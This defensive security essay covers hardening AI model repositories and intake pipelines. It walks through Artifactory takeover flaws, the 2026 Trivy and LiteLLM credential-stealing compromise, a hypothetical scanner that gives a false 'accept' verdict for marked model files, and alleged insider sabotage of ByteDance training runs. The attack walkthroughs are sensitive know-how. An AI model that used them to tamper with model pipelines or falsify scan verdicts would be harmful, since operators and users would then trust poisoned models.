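JFrog published 25 more advisories on 12 August. Two describe ways to corrupt the cache, one of which let an attacker without an account make the server cache untrusted package content. In another, a user with the right to write release bundles (sets of files that Artifactory releases together) could create misleading information about a bundle's promotion. A company that treated this information as proof of approval could have accepted a false record without anyone taking over the server.

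On 28 August JFrog disclosed a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-82329. With Artifactory's default settings, an attacker who could reach the server over the network might become its administrator without an account. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. JFrog does not list turning off Anonymous Access as a remedy.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenInfra Europe’s JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (2026), attacks began on 31 August, only three days after JFrog published the flaw and its fix. That day, attackers took over a server belonging to OpenInfra Europe, part of a foundation that supports open-source software for data centres. The organisation discovered the breach on 15 September, after the server refused access to a legitimate user. It told everyone who had downloaded files from the server since 28 August to stop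 using them, and it had not yet determined the full extent of the damage.

Attackers also exploited older flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that on 11 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA added two more Artifactory flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Because of one of them, CVE-2026-42018, some older versions could give a caller with no account an internal token for the anonymous user, even though Anonymous Access was turned off.

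Patching a server doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) reports attacks on unpatched servers. In SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck advises replacing every administrator token on any self-hosted server that ran a vulnerable version.

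JFrog published 43 advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August. Its list contains only one from the nearly two years before that. The number probably rose because people and AI models were searching the software harder, since it is unlikely to have become so much worse in a month. Other repository managers may have a similar number of flaws that nobody has found yet.

### What survives a takeover

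If an attacker becomes administrator of a server that holds all three stores, every protection the server enforces fails. Checks made by the *consumer*, the program that loads the model, can still work if the values they depend on are stored elsewhere.

| Protection | After the takeover |
|---|---|
| Separate folders or repositories with their own permissions | Fails, because the attacker can change the permissions |
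| A rule against overwriting published versions | Fails if the server enforces it, because the attacker can turn it off |
| Approval tags and promotion records on the server | Fail, because the attacker can write new ones |
| Digests that the consumer gets from the server | Fail, because the attacker can replace a file and its digest together |
| Signatures made with a key on the server | Fail, because the attacker can sign hostile files |
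| Digests stored with the consumer's settings, outside the server | Still work, because an altered file doesn't match |
| Signatures whose private key and list of trusted signers are outside the server | Still detect altered files, but accept an older version with a valid signature |
| A write-once copy in a separate account | Still works, and provides a clean copy for recovery |

It is easy to put the signing key in the wrong place. Artifactory can sign packages for Nix, a package manager, with a key that the operator adds to the repository. Users can then verify that a package came from Artifactory and hasn't been changed since. This helps if an attacker alters files on their way to the user, but not if the attacker has taken over Artifactory, because the attacker's own packages then come from Artifactory too. The promoter should therefore sign approved models on a separate machine and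 upload only the results.

The digests must also be computed before the takeover, because pinning a copy that is already bad gives no protection. A promoter can compute them from its own copy, record them outside the server and then upload the files.

Any OpenInfra Europe users who had recorded digests before 28 August could check their older files against those digests, as Hugging Face users could after the July intrusion.

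Checking the model files covers only part of what a production service downloads. A repository manager usually supplies Python packages as well, so an attacker could replace the library that loads the model or the tool that checks its signature. The organisation needs to pin these packages too, or build them into the service's machine image.

No check by the consumer can stop the attacker from deleting models, copying private ones or stealing the credentials that the server uses to reach other systems. If the help desk refuses every altered file, it may have nothing to run unless it can use the write-once copy or a model already stored on its own machine.

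### One server or one for each trust level

With separate servers, only the intake server has a route to the internet, and it holds only untrusted files. The verified server has no internet route and accepts new files only from the promoter. A third server can hold deployed models. An attacker who takes over the intake server can swap or delete quarantined files but has no rights over approved models. The promoter's digest check catches any file swapped after its scan.

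As with separate cloud accounts, this works only if each server has its own administrators, tokens and keys. Automatic replication is also unsuitable for moving files between trust levels, because it copies them without anyone approving them.

For isolated networks, Artifactory can export a release bundle as an archive and import it on another server, which would suit a one-way link. But the verified server then has to unpack an archive from a less trusted machine, and one of the July flaws was in the code that checks archive paths. It is safer for the promoter to copy the seven model files individually and check their digests.

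The servers still have the same flaws if they run the same software. The flaw of 28 August required only network access, so an attacker on a developer's laptop could have used it against a server of verified models that had no internet route. A firewall can reduce this risk by letting only a few machines connect. The organisation could also keep verified models in a plain storage bucket, so that a flaw in Artifactory wouldn't expose both stores, but developers could then no longer request those models as they would from Hugging Face.

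More servers also mean more upgrades. JFrog released 11 versions in the 7.161 series between 27 July and 2 November 2026, about one every ten days. Not all of them were security releases, but the table is based on staff installing every one, at an illustrative two hours per upgrade.

| | One shared server | Three separate servers |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades, 27 July to 2 November | 11 | 33 |
| Staff time | 22 hours | 66 hours |
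| Servers with an internet route | The only one, which holds every store | The intake server |
| Accounts and permissions | One set | Three sets, which staff must keep apart |
| Getting new versions | Direct download | Somebody must bring them to the two isolated servers |
| What an administrator-level attacker controls | All three stores | One store, unless the attacker finds a way into another |

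Operators can find it hard to judge when it is safe to upgrade the isolated servers less often. JFrog's release of 26 October fixed several high-severity flaws, and JFrog withheld the details to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. That policy is reasonable, but it means operators cannot tell whether an attacker would need an internet route to exploit the flaws.

JFrog updates its cloud service and acknowledges that self-hosted servers take more effort to monitor and update. A company could use the cloud service for intake, which needs the internet anyway, and host only the verified server itself. If it can't afford a second server, it should start by checking digests in the production service against a list stored elsewhere. That costs much less than running another repository manager and still detects altered model files after a takeover.

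## When the scanner is compromised: Trivy, March 2026

An organisation can patch its repository manager promptly and still use it to download a malicious scanner. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner. Many companies run Trivy on their build systems, the machines that automatically test, package and release software. For a few hours, those machines ran code that stole passwords and keys.

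Trivy mainly looks for known vulnerabilities in software and containers, not for problems in model weights. Its compromise still matters for model intake because organisations download and update model scanners in much the same way. They may also use a tool like Trivy to check the containers that run their analysis workers and model servers.

### Credentials that still worked

The attack began with an earlier breach. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. An attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to steal the new credentials during those days, according to GitHub's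 *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

On 19 March the attackers returned and released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also targeted two ready-made build steps: trivy-action, which many build systems use to run Trivy, and setup-trivy, which installs it. Users usually select a version of these steps by its tag, which the project can move to a different commit. The attackers moved nearly all the tags to malicious commits. Three days later they used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a public store of container images.

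| Component | Malicious from (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, all 7 tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| Docker Hub images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 | About 10 hours |

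Aqua gives the number of altered trivy-action tags as 76 in some places and 75 in others. It also gives two reasons why the attackers did not alter the newest tag, 0.35.0. One is that GitHub's immutable releases feature protected it. The other is that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers used to build their forgeries, so they had no reason to replace it. GitHub's site also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, which matters to anyone planning to rely on that feature.

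To forge each tag, the attackers took the latest code, changed one file, and copied the original commit's author, dates and message, so a tag from 2021 still appeared to date from 2021. The changed file had 204 lines. Lines 4 to 105 searched the build system's memory and more than 50 file locations for credentials, encrypted what they found and sent it to a misspelt version of Aqua's web address. The last 99 lines ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

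### The likely route to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call language models from many providers through one interface, so the systems that run it often hold keys for several providers. On 24 March attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, Python's public package index. Both contained code to steal credentials.

Accounts differ on how long these versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via the Trivy and LiteLLM* (2026) at about five hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is probably the best figure because PyPI runs the index. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version without pinning one.

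The compromise probably spread from Trivy to LiteLLM, but this has not been publicly proven. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say the project's security scan ran an unpinned copy of Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They call this their "present understanding" and had hired the security firm Mandiant to confirm the source.

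PyPI and OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) both treat the Trivy route as established. However, the OSV entry is weak as independent confirmation because it places the scan in a GitHub workflow, while Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, a different build service.

### The European Commission and other victims

The theft of data from the European Commission is certain, because the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data on 28 March. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. Its evidence is circumstantial but strong: the Commission was using a compromised version that had arrived through normal updates, the first intrusion came on 19 March, and the attackers targeted the kind of cloud credentials that the malware collected.

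The attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud that carried management rights over other accounts, though CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into those accounts. They took about 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, five days after the attackers stole the key.

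Figures for the wider campaign are less certain, and they cover several compromised tools, not just Trivy. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Hartman (2026) quotes Mandiant's technology chief as knowing of more than 1,000 affected business software environments. Hartman lists the AI company Mercor as a confirmed victim, but says AstraZeneca had not commented on the attackers' claim to have breached it. Australian police estimate that the campaign stole more than 500,000 credentials and potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026). Police charged two alleged members of the group in August, according to Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026).

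### Attacked by a file, or malicious on arrival

The agents that entered Hugging Face in July took over a legitimate program by giving it a hostile dataset. In the Trivy case, the scanner itself was malicious before it opened any files.

A scanner that already contains malware is dangerous as soon as it starts, even if every model in quarantine is harmless. If a clean scanner is attacked by a file it opens, destroying the worker afterwards gives the next delivery a clean scanner. That doesn't help when the malware is in the scanner's own image, because the replacement starts from the same image. Every verdict since the update is suspect, and so is every credential the scanner could reach.

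Isolation protects against both kinds of attack only if it restricts the scanner as tightly as the files. Many companies trust a security tool more than what it examines and give it broader access. This is a mistake under Biba's rules, where running a program counts as reading it. A worker that runs a scanner downloaded straight from the internet is therefore untrusted even before it receives a model.

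The damage depends on what rights the scanner has.

| The scanner can | What a malicious version could do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the quarantine store | Read the waiting models, most of which are public anyway | Without a network connection, it can't send anything out |
| Also use cloud credentials | Steal them, so that the attacker can act from another machine after the worker is gone | How much the credentials allow and how soon they expire |
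| Also write verdicts | Approve a hostile file, or reject a good one such as an urgent replacement | The attacker needs a hostile file in quarantine, and any second scanner must also approve it |
| Also promote | Put the attacker's own file in the verified store | Digests that services already hold, which protect only the versions they already use |

The Commission's case belongs in the second row. If LiteLLM's account is right, its case is closer to the last row, because anyone with credentials to publish a package can in effect promote it for every user. SecAI also belongs in the last row, because its watcher both runs the scanners and holds the promotion token.

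### A false verdict breaks no rule

Aqua's account describes stolen credentials but no altered scan results. The attackers could easily have altered the results too, by replacing the last 99 lines of their file with a command that prints a clean report. Suppose somebody does this to the model scanner of a company with a good staged design, and also publishes a hostile version of the example model with code in one of its pickle shards.

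1. The download service puts the seven files in the quarantine store.
2. The scanner recognises a marker that the attacker put in the shard. It computes the correct digests and reports "accept".
3. The promoter copies the files without parsing them and finds that the digests match.
4. A second person reads the clean report and approves.
5. The promoter signs the digests, and write-once storage locks the files.
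6. The help desk checks the signature and the digests, loads the model and runs the attacker's code.

An untrusted file is now in production, so the separation has failed even though every permission worked. The scanner never wrote to the verified store, and nobody altered an approved file. An auditor who compared the logs with the rules would find no violation, because the design accepts a verdict from the untrusted side and that was all the attacker needed.

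Testing the scanner on known malicious files might not reveal the compromise, because a compromised scanner could detect every malicious file except those with the marker.

This attack is harder than the one in March because the attacker also has to get the company to request a particular model. Stolen credentials are useful straight away, so most attackers will probably prefer them. Someone targeting one particular organisation is more likely to use a false verdict.

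### Pinning the tool

Pinning tools by digest would have stopped most of the March attack. According to GitHub, anyone who referred to Trivy's container images by digest was safe, and so were most users who pinned trivy-action to a full commit identifier. Users who had pinned a commit from before 9 April 2025 were still exposed, because their safe copy of trivy-action fetched a malicious setup-trivy if it ran during those four hours. An organisation therefore has to pin everything a tool downloads as well as the tool itself.

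A version number identifies a file less reliably than a digest does. Until July 2026, someone with a project's publishing credentials could add a new file to an old release on PyPI. PyPI has announced that it now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, though it knew of no one who had abused the earlier policy (quoted in Willison, 2026). PyPI also warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to record installed packages, saves only names and versions.

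A pin also keeps a malicious version in place if that was the version pinned. An engineer who pinned Trivy 0.69.4 during the three hours it was online would have kept the malware until somebody changed the pin. Checking a signature might not have helped either. GitHub's list of malicious files includes a signature for the 0.69.4 container image, which suggests that Trivy's own release process had signed the image.

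### Waiting before an update

A *cooldown* is a rule against installing releases younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, which is longer than any period in the table of Trivy's components and longer than the LiteLLM versions were available. Users with a three-day cooldown would have avoided Trivy 0.69.4 and both LiteLLM releases.

The rule would not have protected them from the altered tags, because those tags belonged to old releases and the forged commits carried old dates. Software that judged age by either would have accepted them at once. An organisation is safer measuring age from the day it first records a digest.

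Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the malware in time. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch raised the first alarm about LiteLLM after the malware crashed his machine, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Trend Micro attributes the crash to a bug that started an endless loop of new processes, and thinks that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. That may be too pessimistic, because PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, outside researchers regularly scan PyPI packages, and Trivy's own team found the altered releases within about three hours. Even so, a three-day wait is not guaranteed to be long enough.

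The main objection to cooldowns is that they also delay security fixes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reviews research that supports both sides. Cox and colleagues linked outdated packages to greater security risk, while Côgo and colleagues showed that developers often have to go back to an older version after a bad release.

The objection is decisive for some software. Attacks on Artifactory's administrator flaw began three days after JFrog published the fix, so a company that waited three days would have been exposed just as they started. The objection is weaker for a scanner in a sealed worker, because an attacker can reach a flaw in it only by getting a hostile file into quarantine, and gains at most a false verdict. The company can also stop accepting models for a few days while it examines a fix, which is seldom possible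 with a server in constant use.

A sensible policy is therefore to install fixes for exposed servers immediately but delay scanner updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, already skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. Somebody should still check that the flaw is real, since an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix.

### Bringing tools in through the same intake

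A new scanner can go through the same steps as a new model. The organisation downloads it once into quarantine, records its digest and runs it on harmless files on a sealed machine. After the cooldown, a second person approves it, and every worker uses that copy. The March malware tried to contact an outside server, which would have raised an alarm on a machine that normally makes no connections.

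A trial run can miss malware that behaves differently under test. The malicious Trivy program checked whether it was running on GitHub's build service. On other machines, it installed a second program that waited five minutes before making contact. The trial should therefore imitate the real environment, with fake credentials in the usual places, and run longer than a typical scan.

A scanner's report on itself is worthless, so something else has to check it. The previous approved version or another maker's scanner can examine it for known malware. Building the scanner from source was a stronger safeguard, at least in this case. The attackers never put their code in Trivy's main branch, so people who built the program from source were safe. Aqua says its commercial version was also unaffected, because it takes in open-source releases late and only after a security review.

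This takes staff time for every update. An organisation with three scanners that each change monthly would have 36 extra approvals a year, which is manageable, but the process would take too much time if every scanner updated daily.

### No secrets, and a second verdict

The best remedy for what happened in March is to run scanners in build environments that hold no credentials. The malware would still have run, but it would have found little worth stealing. LiteLLM is now separating its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments and replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones. CERT-EU advises organisations to review whether their build systems can reach cloud credentials.

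This does not address false verdicts. To guard against those, the organisation needs a second scanner on a separate worker and a promoter that requires both scanners to accept a file. An attacker then has to compromise both scanners or find a malicious file that the uncompromised one misses. The second option is easier than it sounds because scanners miss many of the same attacks.

Using scanners from two makers doesn't guarantee independence either. On 23 March, four days after the Trivy attack, the same group altered tools from Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. An organisation that updated both makers' tools that week could have had two malicious scanners at once. Updating them at least a week apart makes this less likely. When the two scanners disagree about a file, staff should consider whether the one that passed it is at fault.

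### Rescanning after a tool incident

When a scanner turns out to be malicious, the organisation has to find every model it cleared. This is easy if each model's record includes the scanner's digest. If the record includes only the scanner's name, staff must recheck every model scanned while the bad version could have been running.

That period may last longer than the maker's advisory suggests. GitHub warns that malicious Trivy files may remain in intermediate caches after public sites have removed them. A repository manager keeps such a cache, so a company's workers could have kept receiving version 0.69.4 for weeks. Staff should delete the cached copy before they rebuild any worker.

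LiteLLM's recheck is a useful example to follow. Its team examined 20 earlier releases on PyPI and 20 container images. They computed each one's digest, searched it for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with its source code. A company that only downloads models can't compare weights with source code, but it can compare them with the publisher's signed manifest. It then needs to rescan them on a newly built machine, using either a different scanner or a version of the same one from before the incident.

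Rescanning 50 model versions at 10 minutes each takes a little over eight hours on one worker. Deciding whether to keep using the models in the meantime is harder. The organisation should block new promotions at once and suspend any model approved only by the compromised scanner. A model that a second scanner also approved can reasonably stay in service while staff recheck it.

Rescanning can't undo the theft of credentials. In *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises organisations to treat every secret the malicious tool could reach as exposed. For an intake system, this includes any key the worker used to sign its verdicts. Aqua's experience in March is a reason to revoke all old credentials before issuing new ones, even if intake has to stop for a day.

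## Insiders and stolen credentials: the ByteDance case

Someone who steals credentials has to find out what they give access to, whereas an employee already knows and may have used the same access every day for years. One widely reported accusation of insider sabotage in AI concerns Tian Keyu, a former intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Tian and ByteDance still disagree about most of the technical facts, and an appeal is pending.

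### What is confirmed, alleged and denied

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training. The company called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The article's headline gives $10 million in damage as a fact, but that figure came from social media posts.

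ByteDance also told staff in a November notice that the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and had written and altered code to attack its research project in June and July. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes the notice. Company insiders told the same outlet that ByteDance sued because Tian kept denying the attack and blaming another intern. Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

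According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court of first instance awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. Press reports say Tian forfeits all his intern pay. He describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years' pay plus some legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the award includes the forfeited pay.

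Tian gave his account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said that a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader did nothing about it, so he used GPT to write a program that stalled or stopped the intern's jobs. He accepts that this was wrong and accepts the award, but rejects the word "poisoning". The same day, former colleagues published a much more serious account, which five of them have signed.

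| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Stopped or stalled one intern's jobs | Altered shared files, training code and an installed library, so that training failed without a clear error |
| When | June to July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What it affected | One team's research | That intern's experiments only | LlamaGen, an image project, and Goku, a video project |

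The court's finding doesn't settle which version is right, because either stopping a colleague's jobs five times or five months of sabotage could breach a contract. The colleagues signed their statement and describe login records and recovered files, which makes it stronger than the rumours of 2024. But they are parties to the dispute, and Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which retells their account at length, warns that it comes from one side. By 15 October Tian had not publicly responded to the details of the statement.

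The evidence for malicious model files is weaker. In 2024 Wu, writing for TechNode, relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern had used a Hugging Face vulnerability to put destructive code into shared models. ByteDance's published statements mention altered code but not malicious model files.

### Why colleagues' files skip intake

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model that a training program saves partway through, so that work can resume after a failure. Many checkpoints are pickle files, and researchers share them constantly. They aren't downloaded from outside, so they never enter quarantine, and researchers load them into the next program because a colleague made them.

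Sending every checkpoint through intake would be impractical. Suppose a team trains the 8-billion-weight example model itself. A checkpoint that includes the optimiser's running averages can take about 14 bytes per weight, or 112 GB. Saving one every two hours for 30 days produces 360 checkpoints totalling about 40 TB. Scanning them at 10 minutes each would take 60 hours, and most would be obsolete before anyone read the results.

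If 30 people can write to a shared folder, any one of them, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, can tamper with its files. A file's presence in the folder therefore doesn't show that a trustworthy colleague made it. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), 虎嗅's commentary on the case, reports that the former colleagues described such a folder, where members of the group could read and write each other's files to avoid storing and computing several terabytes of data twice.

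Colleagues need only read access to get that saving. If each training job has its own identity, and only that identity can write to the job's folder, colleagues can load the results but not change them. The job can also record each checkpoint's digest somewhere else when it saves the file.

The same measures might have shortened the first episode that the colleagues allege. They say LlamaGen's training failed for weeks because someone had damaged its text-processing component. According to 虎嗅's summary, that person damaged the weights of a language model downloaded from outside, while Z Finance's summary describes damage to text features that the team had computed with that model. Training recovered after the team downloaded the weights again and locked the permissions. If the weights had changed, comparing their digest with the publisher's would have revealed it in minutes. If the features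 had changed, the team could have detected it this way only with a digest it had recorded itself, because no publisher had issued one.

Either way, a check on arrival would have passed the downloaded model, because the alleged damage came later. A digest check before each use would detect changes made after arrival. The colleagues also allege that PyTorch was changed on a training machine and the files' modification dates were then restored, so checking dates would not have revealed the changes. Starting every job from a fresh, digest-checked machine image would remove such changes, as long as the person who made them couldn't also change the image.

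### What a valid login can reach

IBM's X-Force Red team attacks clients' systems with their permission. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes seven scenarios from the team's work on training systems. Each relies on valid credentials, which attackers find in places such as file shares, public code and staff workstations.

| What the attacker holds | Result |
|---|---|
| A data scientist's login | Finds a password for the model registry in a notebook, then copies registered models |
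| A token for the company's code store | Changes training code, which then gives control of a training machine |
| Cloud keys with administrative rights over the training service | Full control of a notebook machine |
| Cloud keys that can only read | A copy of any registered model |
| Cloud keys that can write to storage but only read the registry | Replaces a registered model's files, and the attacker's code runs on deployment |
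| A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Replaces a registered model's files on another cloud platform, with the same result |

The fifth row is the most useful for designing a store. As with Databricks, the model files are in cloud storage with its own permissions, so this account can swap a model without changing the model's registry entry or approval. An auditor who checked only the registry's permissions would conclude that the account couldn't change anything.

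Hawkins doesn't say how many clients or failed attempts there were, so the scenarios show what can work but not how often it does. None of them depends on an unknown software flaw, so installing updates promptly wouldn't prevent them.

He recommends expiring tokens, a second login factor, separate accounts for administering training systems, restricted access to the underlying storage, and integrity checks on models. Some of these stop only someone using stolen credentials, because an insider already has the second factor and connects from an approved network address. He also supplies log searches, including one for Amazon's platform that flags any account that lists models, downloads one and replaces files within 24 hours. An attacker could evade this search by spreading the steps over a week, and a researcher updating their own model might well trigger it.

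### Two approvals out of three

The usual defence against a person who already has rights is to require someone else's approval. The simplest rule is that whoever submits a model can't approve it. A stricter rule, written 2-of-3, requires approval from two people in a group of three.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the approvers for the example model, and somebody else submits it.

- If Ana is dishonest and approves a sabotaged version, she still needs Ben or Chloe. The promotion fails if both of them refuse.
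- If Ana and Ben are both dishonest, or one thief has both of their credentials, the promotion succeeds and Chloe's objection changes nothing.
- If all three are honest but read the same false scan report, they all approve and the sabotaged version goes through.

A rough calculation shows how much the last case matters. If each approver independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a stolen account, the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This is more than 30 times lower than the risk of relying on one person. But if there is also a 1% chance that the scan report is false, as it would be after a compromise like Trivy's, the total risk rises to slightly over 1%, and adding more approvers who read the same report hardly reduces it.

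Each approver therefore needs different evidence. Ben could read a report from a different vendor's scanner, while Chloe compares the digests with the publisher's signed manifest on her own machine. These checks take longer than clicking a button, and if an organisation doesn't allow time for them, its three approvals give no more protection than one.

If a promotion requires approval from k of n people, k dishonest people can force one and n − k + 1 can block one.

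| Rule | Dishonest approvers needed to promote | Needed to block | Chance that enough are available, if each is present 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 97% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 73% |

So 2-of-3 is harder to abuse than a single approver and also easier to work with. But the rule has to count people, and most systems count accounts. An engineer who follows Hawkins's advice has an everyday account and an administrative one, and could submit with the first and approve with the second. If the submitter is also one of the three approvers, the system has to exclude them from that decision.

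### Letting the consumer count

A rule inside the store works only while the store enforces it. The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates, instead has the program that receives the file count the signatures. A signed list names the public keys for each role and the number of signatures required, and the program rejects anything with too few. The design grew out of work in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010).

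People often call these threshold signatures, though cryptographers usually reserve the term for a scheme in which several people, each holding a share of one key, jointly produce a single signature. The Update Framework instead counts ordinary signatures from different keys, which is easier to build and shows who signed.

For the example model, Ana and Ben would each sign the manifest with a key on their own hardware token. The help desk's loading program holds the three public keys and requires two valid signatures, each from a different key. Someone who takes over the store can add files and write approval tags, but can't make the help desk accept a model without two of the three private keys. This would also protect against the scenario in Hawkins's fifth row, because the swapped files wouldn't match the signed manifest.

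The list of keys then becomes the target. The Update Framework puts it under a separate role, called root, with its own keys and threshold. To replace the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign. A company can keep root keys offline because it needs them only a few times a year, for example when an approver leaves.

### Rights that expire, and logs that don't

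An organisation that promotes 50 models a year doesn't need approvers to hold promotion rights permanently. If five people do, their accounts can promote models for a combined 43,800 hours a year, and a thief could use a stolen account at any of those times. If the organisation grants the right to one person for one hour per promotion, the total falls to 50 hours. A thief can still request the right, so a second person has to approve each request, but an insider can still wait for their turn to promote a model.

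Expiry also limits the damage when nobody notices that an account should have been removed. Tian seems to have lost access quickly once he was discovered. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes him as saying that he lost access to every system soon after the company found out. Discovery took longer, about ten days according to Tian and almost five months according to his former colleagues.

The investigators credit a login record with the discovery. After finding altered library code on one machine, they checked who had used it. They say that only Tian had logged in, apart from the machine's owners. He said he had logged in to study the code. The record couldn't prove what he did there, but it gave them a suspect. It would have been worthless if the team had shared one account, as SecAI's programs share one token, or if a suspect could have edited the record.

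The system should therefore send each log, as soon as it writes it, to an account with a different administrator and storage that doesn't allow deletion. This doesn't stop sabotage, but it makes denial harder and protects innocent people whose accounts somebody else has used. The investigators also need to be separated from the suspects. According to the colleagues, Tian was in the group looking for the fault and heard each day what it would test next.

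### The administrator who can rewrite the rules

Somebody has to set up all of these controls, and an administrator who can edit the policy can weaken them. They can lower the required number of approvals from 2 to 1, add two invented approvers or grant themselves the right to promote. None of this breaks a rule, because the policy allows them to change it. Tian's account includes a small example of the problem. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him as saying that the other intern had administrator rights and so could stop people's jobs more openly than Tian could.

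| Measure | Against an approver acting alone | Against the store's administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter can't approve | Stops them approving their own model | Fails; the administrator can remove the rule |
| 2-of-3 approval, counted by the store | Stops them | Fails; the administrator can lower the number or add approvers |
| Promotion rights that expire | Shortens the opportunity | Fails; the administrator can grant the right again |
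| Log in a separately administered account | Identifies them afterwards | Identifies them afterwards; if they switch logging off, the gap is itself a warning |
| 2-of-3 signatures, counted by the consumer | Stops them | Stops them, unless they also control two keys or the consumer |

Only the last measure prevents an administrator of the store from getting a bad model into service. Write-once storage helps with recovery, because in its stricter mode even an administrator can't destroy the approved copy. A two-person rule for editing the policy also constrains the administrator, but only if a system the administrator doesn't run enforces it.

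The consumer also has an administrator, who can replace the loading program with one that requires no signatures. The most an organisation can do is ensure that no one person administers the store, the signing keys, the production machines and the log. A company with 20 engineers can probably manage that, but one with three can't, and might do better to have an outside firm hold the log and one of the root keys.

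This division can get in the way during an emergency, when someone may need full control to restore a service. Many companies therefore keep a sealed emergency account. Using it should alert several people at once, and someone should later review every change made with it.

### The cost to research

Researchers object that controls like these would slow them down. A commentary in 虎嗅 explains that people who debug large training runs routinely edit library code, so they need broad rights on the machines. ByteDance's team was also racing competitors, since OpenAI had shown its video model Sora in February 2024 and the Chinese company Kuaishou released a rival in June. The commentary argues that nobody was going to slow their own experiments to guard against colleagues.

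The standard reply is to leave experiments alone and apply the controls only at promotion, which takes much less staff time. If two approvers spend 20 minutes each on every promotion, fifty promotions a year take about 33 hours. Approving the 360 checkpoints of one training run the same way would take 240 hours.

This reply doesn't fit the ByteDance case. On every account, the harm was to experiments in progress, and it didn't depend on a model reaching a verified store. Controls at promotion would have protected ByteDance's products, which the company says were never affected, but not the researchers' work. The researchers needed simpler protection inside the research area: folders that only their owner can write to, separate identities for jobs, recorded digests and a login record. None of these measures requires anyone to wait for approval, though someone has to set them up and deal with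 the exceptions.

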